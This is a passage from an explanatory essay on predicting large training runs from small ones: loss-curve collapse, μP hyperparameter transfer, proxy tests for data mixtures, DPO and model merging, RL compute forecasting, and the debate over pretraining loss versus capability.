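Scaling laws usually predict only the final loss. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that under certain conditions the whole loss curve of a large run can be predicted from a small model's. They divided the loss at each point by the final loss and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. Curves from models of very different sizes then fell almost exactly on top of one another, which researchers call collapse.

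The curves coincide only if three things are the same for every model: the shape of the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and a quantity called the AdamW timescale,

τ = B ÷ (ηλD)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of tokens. Weight decay gradually erases old updates, so the model's parameters behave like a running average of recent ones. The timescale is roughly the fraction of the run that this average covers. With a constant learning rate, a short timescale brings the loss down quickly at first but leaves more noise in the parameters, so the loss levels off higher. The released Llama 2 models differ in tokens per parameter and in timescale, and their curves do not coincide.

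The team, at the chip company Cerebras, used this to train a family of models called Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The final loss is unknown during a run, so they estimated it by lining up part of the curve with that of a smaller model. This revealed a fault in the 1.8-billion-parameter model. Its ordinary loss curve showed a rise only after 90% of training, but comparison with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had started to go wrong at about 60%, just after the team restarted the job on a different allocation of computers. They traced the problem to a numerical error that occurred only when the software split the data into batches of certain sizes, fixed it, and resumed from before the fault.

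Collapse also makes early stopping more reliable. A developer trains a small model for each combination of the three conditions and trains the large model partway at each candidate setting. The developer then finds the final loss that best aligns each partial curve with the matching small model's curve, and keeps the setting with the lowest predicted final loss. When Bergsma and colleagues tuned weight decay this way, they found a nearly optimal value after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter model. Picking the run with the lowest loss so far worked early on for the larger model but failed for the smaller one.

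This deals with the slow starters that ordinary early stopping eliminates, but it's still expensive at full size. Running 16 candidates of a $500 million model for 10% of their training and then finishing the best one would cost $1.25 billion. If the forecasts needed 30% of training, the cost would be $2.75 billion, compared with $1.5 billion for the repeated halving described earlier. A frontier developer would probably save the most by catching faults sooner. If a run goes wrong at 60% and nobody notices until 90%, the wasted training costs $150 million.

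The method has been less exact in some cases. Among the Celerity models with the most data per parameter, the larger ones drifted from the common curve late in training because their training loss fell faster than expected, although their loss on unseen text stayed on track. The largest Celerity model was also far smaller than a frontier model. When a large run leaves the curve, the developer learns that something has changed and roughly when, but still has to find out whether the cause is a fault, the data or a real effect of scale.

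## Carrying hyperparameters from small models to large ones

Small runs can help a developer choose a training method, but the large run still needs a learning rate, a batch size and a dozen other settings. Searching for them at full size costs too much, so the developer can instead tune a small proxy model and use the result to work out the large model's settings. This is called hyperparameter transfer.

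### Why the best learning rate moves

Copying the settings unchanged can ruin the large run. In *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, Lingle (2024) trained transformers of three widths with Adam at five learning rates. Width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. The table gives the final losses.

| Width | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
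| 128 | 3.84 | 3.76 | 3.71 | 3.88 | 4.03 |
| 512 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 3.38 | 7.40 |
| 2,048 | 2.74 | 2.90 | 7.25 | 7.48 | 7.31 |

Each time the width grows fourfold, the best rate falls fourfold, so the lowest loss moves one column to the left. At the rate that suits the narrowest model, the widest model ends with a loss of 7.25 instead of 2.74, which means training has failed. Since 0.001 was the lowest rate tested, the widest model might do better with a lower one.

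### Deriving the rules

The maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of rules for removing this drift. Its original derivation used difficult mathematics about infinitely wide networks. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) derives the same rules from two simple requirements. As the width grows, the numbers inside each layer should stay about the same size, and so should the change that one update makes to them. If the changes grew with width, training would diverge, and if they shrank, the layers of a very wide model would hardly learn.

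Consider a neuron that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Each input has a size of about 1.

Before training, the weights are random and independent of the inputs, so the positive and negative terms in the sum mostly cancel. If the weights have a typical size of σ, the sum has a typical size of σ√n. The developer sets σ to 1/√n to keep that size near 1.

The effects of an update add up instead, because each weight's gradient is proportional to that weight's input. Under Adam, this shifts the neuron's output by about ηn, so the learning rate has to be proportional to 1/n.

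The same reasoning gives different rules for other parts of the network:

- In the embedding layer, each token looks up its own list of numbers. Nothing is added up across the width, so the starting values and the learning rate stay the same.
- In the output layer, even the starting weights add up. Gradients reach the earlier layers through these weights, so training pushes the layer's inputs in the direction of the weights. With starting weights of size 1/√n, the output would grow as √n, so the right size is 1/n. The learning rate is again proportional to 1/n.
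- In attention, the network compares two lists of d numbers by multiplying them pair by pair and adding the results. Transformers normally divide the sum by √d, which suits unrelated lists. Training makes the lists related, so μP divides by d.

In the earlier example, the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.001, and the developer wants to train a model 32 times as wide. With the adjustable constants in the rules set to 1, the settings change as follows.

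| Part of the network | Size of starting weights, width 256 | Width 8,192 | Learning rate, width 256 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Middle layers | 0.063 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| Output layer | 0.0039 | 0.00012 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |

With a learning rate of 0.001, one update at width 256 can shift a middle-layer neuron's output by up to 256 × 0.001, or about 0.26. At width 8,192, the same learning rate could shift it by up to 8.2, about eight times the output's normal size. Dividing the learning rate by 32 brings the maximum shift back to about 0.26.

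The developer could also divide the learning rate by 32 for the whole network, but then the embeddings would learn 32 times more slowly. *Tensor Programs V* gives this as the reason a wide model trained with μP should beat an ordinary one, even if the developer tuned the ordinary model's learning rate at full size.

### The GPT-3 test and a larger one

The best-known test of μP was done in 2022 on GPT-3. The *Tensor Programs V* team made a 40-million-parameter proxy by reducing the width of the 6.7-billion-parameter model from 4,096 to 256, then tuned the proxy by random search for 7% of the cost of pretraining. With the transferred settings, the large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 when the team retrained it with OpenAI's original settings. The version with transferred settings did about as well on tests as a GPT-3 model twice its size.

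The team acknowledged two flaws in the comparison. They mistakenly retrained the baseline with a different form of attention. They also trained the μP model at a higher precision than the baseline, because it repeatedly had numerical problems. Either difference could account for some of the gain.

A smaller test in the same paper was better controlled. For a translation model with 40 million parameters, the same amount of compute allowed either 5 random trials at full size (direct tuning) or 64 at a quarter of the width (transfer). The team repeated each search 25 times. The median translation scores were close, at 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning, but the bottom quarter of searches scored 35.27 or lower with transfer and 33.62 or lower with direct tuning. Copying the small model's settings without μP made training diverge.

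Neither test showed that the transferred learning rate was the best one for the large model. Lingle checked this by training models of 2 million, 40 million, 600 million and 10 billion parameters at three learning rates each. Under μP, the same base rate was best for all four models.

At 10 billion parameters, a learning rate four times too high raised the loss by only 0.002, but one four times too low raised it by 0.071. By the Chinchilla formula, making up the larger increase would take very roughly two and a half times as much compute. Tests with a finer set of rates also showed that the best rate shifted slightly as the models got wider.

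### Depth, batch size and duration

The original μP theory covers only width, so a proxy should match the target in other respects, including the amount of training data. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call this the most significant limitation of μP. Matching the amount of data makes tuning much more expensive. For a $500 million run, a trial with 1/1,000 of the parameters costs $500,000 if the proxy trains on all the tokens, but $500 if the tokens shrink in proportion.

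Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) worked out rules for the other dimensions in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, starting from an existing rule for depth. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which can grow as the model gets deeper. To limit this growth, the rule divides each block's output by a power of the depth. The theory allows any power between ½ and 1, and the best learning rate carried over at both ½ and 1.

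The rule for batch size comes from treating training as a random walk. With small batches, the gradient is mostly noise, so a step of Adam is a random move of size η, the learning rate, plus a small push in a useful direction. Over k steps, the random moves partly cancel and add up to about η√k. The pushes all go the same way, so their sum is proportional to ηk/σ, where σ is the size of the noise in the gradient.

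A batch four times as large halves the noise and needs only a quarter as many steps to get through the same data. If the developer also doubles the learning rate, neither total changes:

random moves: 2η × √(k/4) = η√k

useful pushes: 2η × (k/4) ÷ (σ/2) = ηk/σ

The learning rate should therefore grow as the square root of the batch size. Weight decay follows the same rule.

For longer training, Mlodozeniec and colleagues rely more on experiment. Four times as much data at the same batch size takes four times as many steps. Halving the learning rate then leaves the random moves unchanged and doubles the useful pushes. They propose this as a hypothesis, and in their tests the best rate did fall roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. In combination, the rules multiply both the learning rate and the weight decay by

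√(increase in batch size ÷ increase in tokens)

Training with 100 times the tokens (D) and 25 times the batch size (B) means halving both the learning rate (η) and the weight decay (λ), in addition to any change for width. These rules also keep the AdamW timescale, B ÷ (ηλD), constant. Bergsma and colleagues found that the loss curves of small and large models coincide when this timescale is constant and certain other conditions hold.

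The rules do not cover the shape of the learning-rate schedule. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested 4,842 schedules on a model with 121 million parameters and compared the best ones for five lengths of training. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one, so a developer can't get the best long schedule by extending the best short one.

### Tuning 79 settings at once

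Transfer lets a developer search over many more settings than would be possible at full size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues gave each part of the network its own learning rate, weight decay, starting values and other settings. They tuned all 79 settings on a model with 50 million parameters. Plain random search worked badly because many combinations made training diverge, so they sampled close to the best combination so far and narrowed the range whenever progress stalled. The search was limited to 5,000 trials and took 6,730 chip-hours, or about $13,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

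At that size, a model with one shared value for each setting needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. When the researchers transferred both sets of values to models trained with several hundred times as much compute, the ratio fell to about 1.3. They do not know whether the transfer was imperfect or whether large models benefit less from tuning the settings in such detail.

Zhou and colleagues tried a more limited version, tuning separate learning rates for four groups of parameters, and found almost no benefit. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the loss changed by no more than 0.01. By the Chinchilla formula, a change of 0.01 could still be equivalent to almost a tenth of the compute for such a model.

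The proxy can also be too small. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues used a learning rate tuned on a 58-million-parameter model to train one with 483 million parameters, the loss was slightly worse than it could have been. With a 136-million-parameter proxy, the difference almost disappeared. Lavie and colleagues suggest a width of about 500 as a practical minimum.

### Why transfer works, and when it fails

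In theory, the best settings under μP approach a limit as width grows, but the theory doesn't give the rate. *Tensor Programs V* noted a puzzle: if a narrow model were close to the limit in every respect, nobody would need to train a wide one. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate stabilizes at a width where further widening would still lower the loss substantially.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* makes this precise by comparing two quantities. The loss gap is how much worse a model of width n is than an infinitely wide one when each has its own best settings. The transfer penalty is how much worse the infinitely wide model does with the settings that are best at width n. The paper proves that, for large budgets, tuning a small model and transferring the result beats direct tuning exactly when the transfer penalty shrinks faster than the loss gap.

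The penalty shrinks faster than the error in the settings because the loss is shaped like a bowl around the best settings. Halving the error in a setting cuts the penalty to a quarter. In one simple regression model where both quantities can be calculated, a tenfold increase in width reduces the loss gap about tenfold and the penalty about a hundredfold.

For language models, they split the fall in loss at each step into contributions from different directions in each layer. In a small transformer trained with Adam, 60 leading directions per layer produced most of the fall, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The other directions contributed more as the model got wider, but by an amount that depended little on the learning rate. The best rate at width 128 was also practically the best at width 2,048. They conjecture that this pattern is general, in which case the leading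 directions determine the best learning rate and the others account for the advantage of a larger model. The evidence is qualitative, since measuring the two gaps accurately on realistic models would take too much compute.

Transfer was less reliable with Muon, which spreads the decrease in loss over many more directions. The best learning rate shifted more as the model got wider, and a rate tuned at width 128 gave noticeably worse results at the largest widths.

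Two artificial tasks show how transfer can fail even under μP. In one, a two-layer network had to learn whether a point lay inside a ball, a task that requires a very wide network. The best learning rate settled so slowly as width increased that tuning a narrow network had no advantage over tuning the wide one directly. In the other, the best rate changed abruptly at width 8,192, so a developer who had tested only narrower networks would have had no warning.

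Ordinary design choices can also prevent transfer. Lingle found three examples in transformers:

- Many models have trainable multipliers in their normalization layers. With the learning rate that μP prescribes for these multipliers, the best overall rate did not transfer reliably. Leaving them out fixed the problem and improved the largest models.
- With the usual division by √d in attention, transfer from the narrowest model failed. In theory this should not have mattered, because d was the same at every width. Transfer returned when Lingle used higher numerical precision and averaged three runs, so rounding and noise were probably to blame.
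- With the standard form of weight decay, the smallest model's best rate was wrong for the larger ones. It helped to train the proxy without weight decay and add it only for the large model.

A developer might not discover these problems without training at several sizes. The rules themselves can also be wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that an earlier extension of μP had the wrong rule for a small constant in AdamW, and that this was enough to make their implementation fail its checks.

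### Fitting the best settings directly

A developer can do without the theory by finding the best settings at several small sizes and fitting a power law to them. DeepSeek did this in 2024, fitting batch size and learning rate as functions of the compute budget. *Predictable Scale* (2025) introduced a formula called Step Law, in which the best learning rate depends on both model size and data, and the best batch size mainly on data. The paper reports that Step Law comes closer to the true best settings than earlier formulas.

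Fitted laws sometimes agree with theory. Bergsma and colleagues fitted laws for weight decay and batch size in *Power Lines* (2025), and Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider their own rules compatible with those laws.

However, fitted laws do not always agree. In the formula of Zhou and colleagues, the best learning rate scales as model size to the power −0.22. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives an exponent of about −0.54. For a model a thousand times larger trained on the same data, the first formula lowers the rate about 5-fold and the second about 42-fold.

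Both could be right for the models they describe, because the exponent depends on how the model is enlarged, which a single formula in terms of parameters doesn't capture. If a developer only widens a model, the number of parameters grows as the square of the width, so the μP rule for the middle layers corresponds to an exponent of −0.5. If width and depth grow together, parameters grow roughly as the cube of the width, and the exponent is about −0.33 before any adjustment for depth.

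According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large language model, the fitted law depended strongly on the form of the equation and on the dataset the team used to measure the loss. The team compared its prediction with a formula from the developers of Laguna, another model that uses Muon. After a rough correction for different learning-rate schedules, the team's predicted learning rate was still about 60% higher than the formula's.

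### Which works better for the same money

The comparison by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to answering this. They did not give the two methods equal compute, but their descriptions allow an estimate of how much each used. They fitted the formula to runs of about 120 billion tokens each. For μP, they tried seven learning rates and seven sizes of starting weights on a 2-billion-parameter proxy, with about 200 billion tokens per run.

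These are mixture-of-experts models. If each token uses about an eighth of the parameters, as in the 4-billion-parameter target model, the runs for the fitted formula would cost roughly $10,000 at the H800 prices used earlier. The μP search would cost about the same if the team varied one setting at a time, or $34,000 if it tried every combination. The fitted formula therefore didn't use noticeably more compute, and it produced the better model. After the learning rate came down at the end of training, its 4-billion-parameter model scored 1.3 points higher than the μP model on an English knowledge test and 2.2 points higher on a Chinese one.

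Zhou and colleagues think that newer architectures have removed part of the problem that μP solves. Their models use QK-norm, which normalizes the two lists of numbers that attention compares. With QK-norm, the internal signals stayed stable as width grew, even with ordinary settings. When they removed it, attention scores grew sharply with width, as the theory predicts.

The test covered only a short extrapolation. The largest target model had four times as many parameters as the largest model used in the fit and was trained on about four times as many tokens. A small error in an exponent does little harm when extrapolating that far. An error of 0.05 changes the learning rate by 7% when the model grows fourfold, but by about 50% when it grows 4,000-fold, the range over which Lingle tested μP. Lingle did not test a fitted formula alongside μP, so it is unclear which would have done better.

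The cost of tuning hardly matters to a frontier developer, since even $34,000 is less than 0.01% of the cost of a $500 million run. The developer needs to know how well each method works on models far larger than those used to tune it, but Zhou and colleagues did not test how large that gap can get before either method fails.

### Learning rules found by search

Search can also produce the learning rule itself, but the best learning rate for such a rule still changes with the model's width. Lion, which Google found by evolutionary search, moves every weight by the same amount, so the argument for dividing the learning rate by the width applies to it directly. In Lingle's tests, a single set of runs on the smallest model gave the wrong rate for larger ones, but the average of three sets gave the right one.

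*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) went further and replaced the formula with a learned optimiser, a set of small neural networks that take in the gradients and compute the change to each parameter. The team trained VeLO on many kinds of small task, using about 2.9 million hours on Google's AI chips (4,000 TPU-months). VeLO has no learning rate to tune. On half of the team's test tasks, it was at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on 14% more than 16 times as fast.

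As *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out, VeLO still needs one input from the user, who must specify in advance how many steps the run will last. It also did poorly on models much larger than those in its training tasks. Based on the argument about width, one cause may be that updates sized for narrow networks add up to too large a shift in a wide one.

In *μLO* (2024), Thérien and colleagues derived μP rules for two types of learned optimiser and trained the optimisers under those rules. The resulting optimisers worked much better on networks wider than any used in their training. They also did better on deeper networks and longer runs, which the rules for width do not cover.

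Learned optimisers now take far less compute to train. *Celo* (2025) describes one trained in 24 GPU-hours, and *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained in less than seven. But Huang and colleagues write that learned optimisers often still cannot compete with Adam and Muon. They attribute this to training mostly on short runs, a weakness that better rules for width would not fix.

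## Small tests of data and post-training

Developers can't calculate which text to train a model on, although they can calculate how the learning rate should change as a network gets wider. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that developers have little theory or intuition to guide them, so they compare datasets by training models on them. The choice matters a great deal, since better data contributed more than better model recipes in Patel and Han's experiments. Post-training involves many similar choices, and small models are an uncertain guide to those too.

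### Choosing a mixture

A developer has to decide how much training text to take from each source, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. DoReMi, a method that researchers at Google and Stanford published in 2023, chooses this mixture with two small runs. The developer trains a reference model on a default mixture, then trains a proxy model of the same size while a program adjusts the mixture. At each step, the program compares the two models' losses on every source and gives more weight to the sources where the proxy is furthest behind. A large gap suggests that the proxy can still learn something there, because a model of the same size already has. The average weights over the run become the mixture for the large model. *αTransfer* (Huang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) cites the original example, in which a proxy with 280 million parameters set the mixture for a model with 8 billion.

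RegMix (2024) trained 512 models of about a million parameters, each on a billion tokens from a random data mixture. It then fitted a regression that predicts loss from the mixture and used it to find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. A billion-parameter model trained on that mixture did better than the other candidates of its size. The 512 small runs take about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total, or roughly $7 at the H800 prices used earlier, though the actual cost would be higher because tiny models use chips inefficiently.

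Both methods assume that a data mixture that suits a small model also suits a large one. This assumption can fail if the large run uses up a source and has to repeat it. Imbue tried to avoid this problem by shortening the datasets in its small trials.

### How often a small model picks the better dataset

*DataDecide* (2025), a project of the research institute AI2, tested the assumption on whole datasets. The team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets and scored them on ten tasks. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better results with a small model also did so with the largest. With the 150-million-parameter model, it did for about 80% of the 300 pairs. About 60 predictions were therefore wrong, compared with about 150 for guessing.

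If the number of tokens shrinks with the model, testing all 25 datasets at 150 million parameters would cost about $760 at the H800 prices, compared with $34,000 at a billion. Counting the errors may also overstate their harm, because datasets with nearly equal results are the easiest to put in the wrong order, and a developer who picks the wrong one of those loses little.

The team also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at a single size. This is not very surprising, because a comparison of two forecasts contains the errors of both. Small models predicted results on MMLU and ARC, two sets of exam-style questions, with much less compute than they needed for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Results on SocialIQA, which asks about social situations, were hard to predict from any size.

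### When the learning rate decides the winner

Experiments like these usually train every model of a given size with the same hyperparameters, so that the comparison is fair. But at a large developer, one team recommends a dataset and another then tunes the hyperparameters for it. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the data team should look for the dataset that gives the lowest loss when each has its own best hyperparameters instead of shared ones.

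The two approaches can produce different results. The researchers trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a public collection of web text, and on a version of it with more of the repeated text removed. At one ordinary learning rate, DCLM gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores. At a slightly higher rate, the version with less repetition did better on both.

They explain the reversal by looking at a single step of gradient descent. The loss on test text changes by about

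−ηa + ½η²b

where η is the learning rate. The number a measures how well the direction that reduces loss on the training text also reduces it on the test text, and b measures how sharply the test loss curves upwards along that direction. Here is an invented example with two datasets.

| Learning rate | Dataset P (a = 1.0, b = 10) | Dataset Q (a = 0.8, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0079 |
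| 0.1 | −0.050 | −0.070 |

P reduces the loss more at the low rate, where the squared term has little effect, but Q reduces it more at the high rate, where the curvature cancels half of P's progress.

The proposed remedy is to train every proxy at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ for a language model. The resulting models are poor, but the developer only needs to know how the datasets rank.

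However, the one-step argument doesn't show that the ranking at a low rate is the right one. In the example, P can reduce the loss by at most 0.05, at a rate of 0.1, while Q can reduce it by 0.16, at a rate of 0.4. Q is therefore the better dataset when each is trained at its best rate, but the low-rate test would rank it below P. Wang and colleagues have a proof that this should not happen in random feature models, which are simple networks in which only the last layer learns. If such a network is wide enough and the rate is low enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as they would by the lowest loss an infinitely wide network could reach. But all the layers learn in a language model, so the case for low-rate tests there depends on experiments.

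The researchers built 23 datasets that differed in source mixture, quality filters and amount of repeated text. They trained larger models, with up to a billion parameters, on each dataset and tuned the hyperparameters separately for each. The project took more than 20,000 runs. They measured agreement between small and large models by rank correlation, which is 1 if the datasets come in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. With the usual learning rates, the correlation was below 0.75 for all three types of proxy. With learning rates below 10⁻⁴, it was above 0.92.

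If the losses are spread roughly like a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs are in the right order (close to the figure in *DataDecide*), and 0.92 means about 88%. Raising the correlation from 0.75 to 0.92 by using low learning rates would therefore prevent nearly half of the wrong decisions. Some of those decisions make a large difference to the loss. When the developer kept only the few datasets that ranked highest with the usual kind of proxy, training on the best of them could give a loss more than 0.25 higher than training on the best dataset available.

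The larger models had only about ten times as many parameters as the proxies, and none of the runs repeated any text. The method's main strength is also a risk, because if the ranking at a low rate hardly changes with model size, the method cannot detect a dataset whose benefit does depend on size. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering is such a case. The high correlations suggest that such cases are rare up to a billion parameters.

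A well-funded developer could instead tune the proxy for each dataset. Wang and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive even for small models, but whether it is depends on the budget. At the H800 prices, training a model with 125 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter costs about $4, so trying ten learning rates on each of 23 datasets would cost about $1,000. The same search with a billion-parameter model would cost $62,000, which is little for a company preparing a $500 million run.

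### Many trials from one pretrained model

Trials of post-training cost less because they can all start from the same pretrained model, so the developer pays for pretraining only once. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* reports more than 90 runs on models of up to 14 billion parameters, which together took 8,454 chip-hours, or about $17,000 at $2 per hour. Alibaba pretrained the largest of these models, Qwen3-14B, on about 36 trillion tokens, which would cost nearly $7 million at the H800 prices.

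The runs used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one. The team varied the learning rate and a setting called β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. They tried the same nine combinations on Qwen3 models of five sizes and scored the resulting models on four benchmarks in which another AI model judges the answers.

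The settings made a large difference. At 4 billion parameters, the judge would be expected to prefer an answer from the best setting tested over one from the worst about 84% of the time. The worst settings left the model weaker than it was before DPO.

The nine settings ranked in a similar order at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.70), and also at 4, 8 and 14 billion (0.48 to 0.82). But every correlation between the two smaller sizes and the three larger ones was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. The setting with the best average across all eleven of the study's tests at 1.7 billion parameters had the worst average at 4 billion.

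A short run on the target model was a better guide. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that led after 30% of training was also the best at the end. Running nine settings for 30% of training and finishing only the leader takes as much compute as 3.4 full runs, instead of nine. The early ranking was less reliable in larger models. Its correlation with the final ranking fell from 0.85 at 4 billion parameters to 0.63 at 14 billion.

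The reversal between small and large models is weaker evidence than it looks. With nine settings, chance could plausibly explain any correlation between about -0.7 and 0.7, and the team trained each setting only once. At 0.6 billion parameters, two AI judges disagreed about the ranking, so it may be mostly noise. But the judges agreed closely at 1.7 billion and above, so the choice of judge can't explain the reversal between 1.7 and 4 billion.

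The study also gives a reason to distrust loss in post-training. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss (the DPO loss on unseen preference pairs) gave a result about halfway between the best and the worst. Settings also did not carry over between datasets. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of the nine settings for one set of preference data was the worst for another.

### Merging models

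Huang and colleagues got much better transfer within the same Qwen3 family, for a different choice. Model merging combines several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, each trained for its own task, into a single model:

merged model = θ₀ + α₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + α₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

Here θ₀ is the parameters of the pretrained model, and θ₁, θ₂, … are those of the fine-tuned copies. Each bracket is the change that fine-tuning made, and the coefficient α sets how much of that change to add. In the simplest methods, finding good coefficients takes no further training, but the developer has to build and test a merged model for each combination.

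The researchers sampled combinations of coefficients for four language tasks and compared their rankings in models of different sizes. The correlation was 0.94 between models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and 0.90 between 0.6 and 4 billion. For the 4-billion-parameter model, searching on the smallest model instead took six minutes rather than 67 and gave the same accuracy, 76.0%. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 76.4% with a direct search to 74.6% with transferred coefficients.

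The identical accuracy is less impressive than the correlations, because all the tasks in these language tests shared one coefficient and the search tried only a limited set of values. Both searches presumably picked the same value. Transfer worked less well on image models, where accuracy with one merging method fell from 79.1% to 72.1%. The correlation was lowest, at 0.58, between two image models that divide pictures into pieces of different sizes, and Huang and colleagues suspect that this difference caused the problem. A brief search on the large model, starting from the transferred coefficients, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

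Huang and colleagues think merging coefficients carry over across model sizes because they mainly reflect how the tasks relate to each other, which does not depend on size. By contrast, the reasoning behind μP implies that the best learning rate for DPO should fall as models get wider. It did fall from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, but it rose between 0.6 and 1.7 billion, so width cannot be the whole explanation. Neither team tested why merging coefficients transfer and learning rates don't.

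### Forecasting a reinforcement learning run

Reinforcement learning can use far more compute than DPO, and a developer would like to know early whether a run is worth finishing. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solves as training continues:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

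R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches, M is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It levels off because the share solved cannot exceed 100%.

The project used more than 400,000 chip-hours, which would cost over $800,000 at $2 each. Its longest run trained a model of 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

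The researchers found that some training choices change the ceiling, while others mostly change how fast the model approaches it, so a recipe that leads early can later fall behind. Suppose two recipes start from a model that solves 20% of the problems, and B is 1 for both. Recipe X has a ceiling of 55% and gets halfway from 20% to that ceiling after 1,000 chip-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 65% but takes 4,000 chip-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 chip-hours, X solves 37.5% of the problems and Y solves 29%. Y overtakes X at 9,500 chip-hours, and after 100,000 it solves 63% compared with 55% for X.

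Fitting the curve reveals the ceiling only if the trial is long enough. While C is much smaller than M, the gain is roughly (A − R₀) × (C ÷ M)^B, so a high ceiling with a large M looks the same as a low ceiling with a small M. The developer has to continue the trial until the improvement begins to slow. This is similar to estimating the floor of a pretraining scaling law, but the extrapolation here is much shorter, only two to three times the compute.

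Each of these forecasts also covers only one run on one model. They help a developer decide which candidates to stop, as the comparison of partial loss curves described earlier does. They do not show that the better recipe on a small model will also be better on a large one, which did not hold for the DPO settings.

### Equal loss, different ability

Post-training matters more to the argument about search if it accounts for much of what a finished model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence on this at the end of 2026, in a debate about whether developers should agree on limits based on pretraining loss.

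In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for loss as the main measure of progress. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results when the company began giving it open mathematical problems. In his account, pretraining creates abilities and reinforcement learning draws them out. He concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss.

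Kaplan replied by comparing models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The gap is larger between OpenAI's models. o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 149 to GPT-4o's 127. It also scored higher than GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss.

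In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so a Claude model's loss is not comparable with a GPT model's.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the balance between pre-training and post-training has shifted more than once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the move to reasoning models. Loss has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3. Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact of a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

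Even an accurate forecast of pretraining loss would have missed the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Such a forecast can still help a developer choose between two optimisers if the model with the lower loss also does better after reinforcement learning. Kaplan's comparison doesn't test that. A direct test would be to give several pretrained models the same reinforcement learning and check whether their ranking stayed the same. Li, Gai and colleagues found that Muon's lead over AdamW could reverse after fine-tuning, which is a reason to doubt that the ranking would always hold.

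The growing role of post-training supports premise 3 of the argument about search, because small runs predict loss much better than they predict the best settings for post-training. But it weakens premise 2, because a developer can test those settings on the large model itself without paying for pretraining again. How much it weakens premise 2 depends on the price of the extra training. Nine full DPO runs are cheap compared with pretraining, but nine full runs of reinforcement learning may not be if developers keep putting more compute into that stage.

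## What explanation adds to prediction

Scaling laws, hyperparameter transfer and small proxy models all help a developer predict what will work in a large run, but only some of them rest on an explanation. One way to find out what an explanation contributes is to ask whether the developer would still get the same gain after replacing it with a fitted rule that predicts equally well.

The test should compare the explanation with a rule that matches it wherever people have taken measurements, because no one could obtain by fitting a rule that also had to predict equally well under conditions nobody has tried. By this standard, μP added little in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, where a fitted formula produced the better model, though only over a short extrapolation. Two other cases have a longer history.

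### Where to put the normalization

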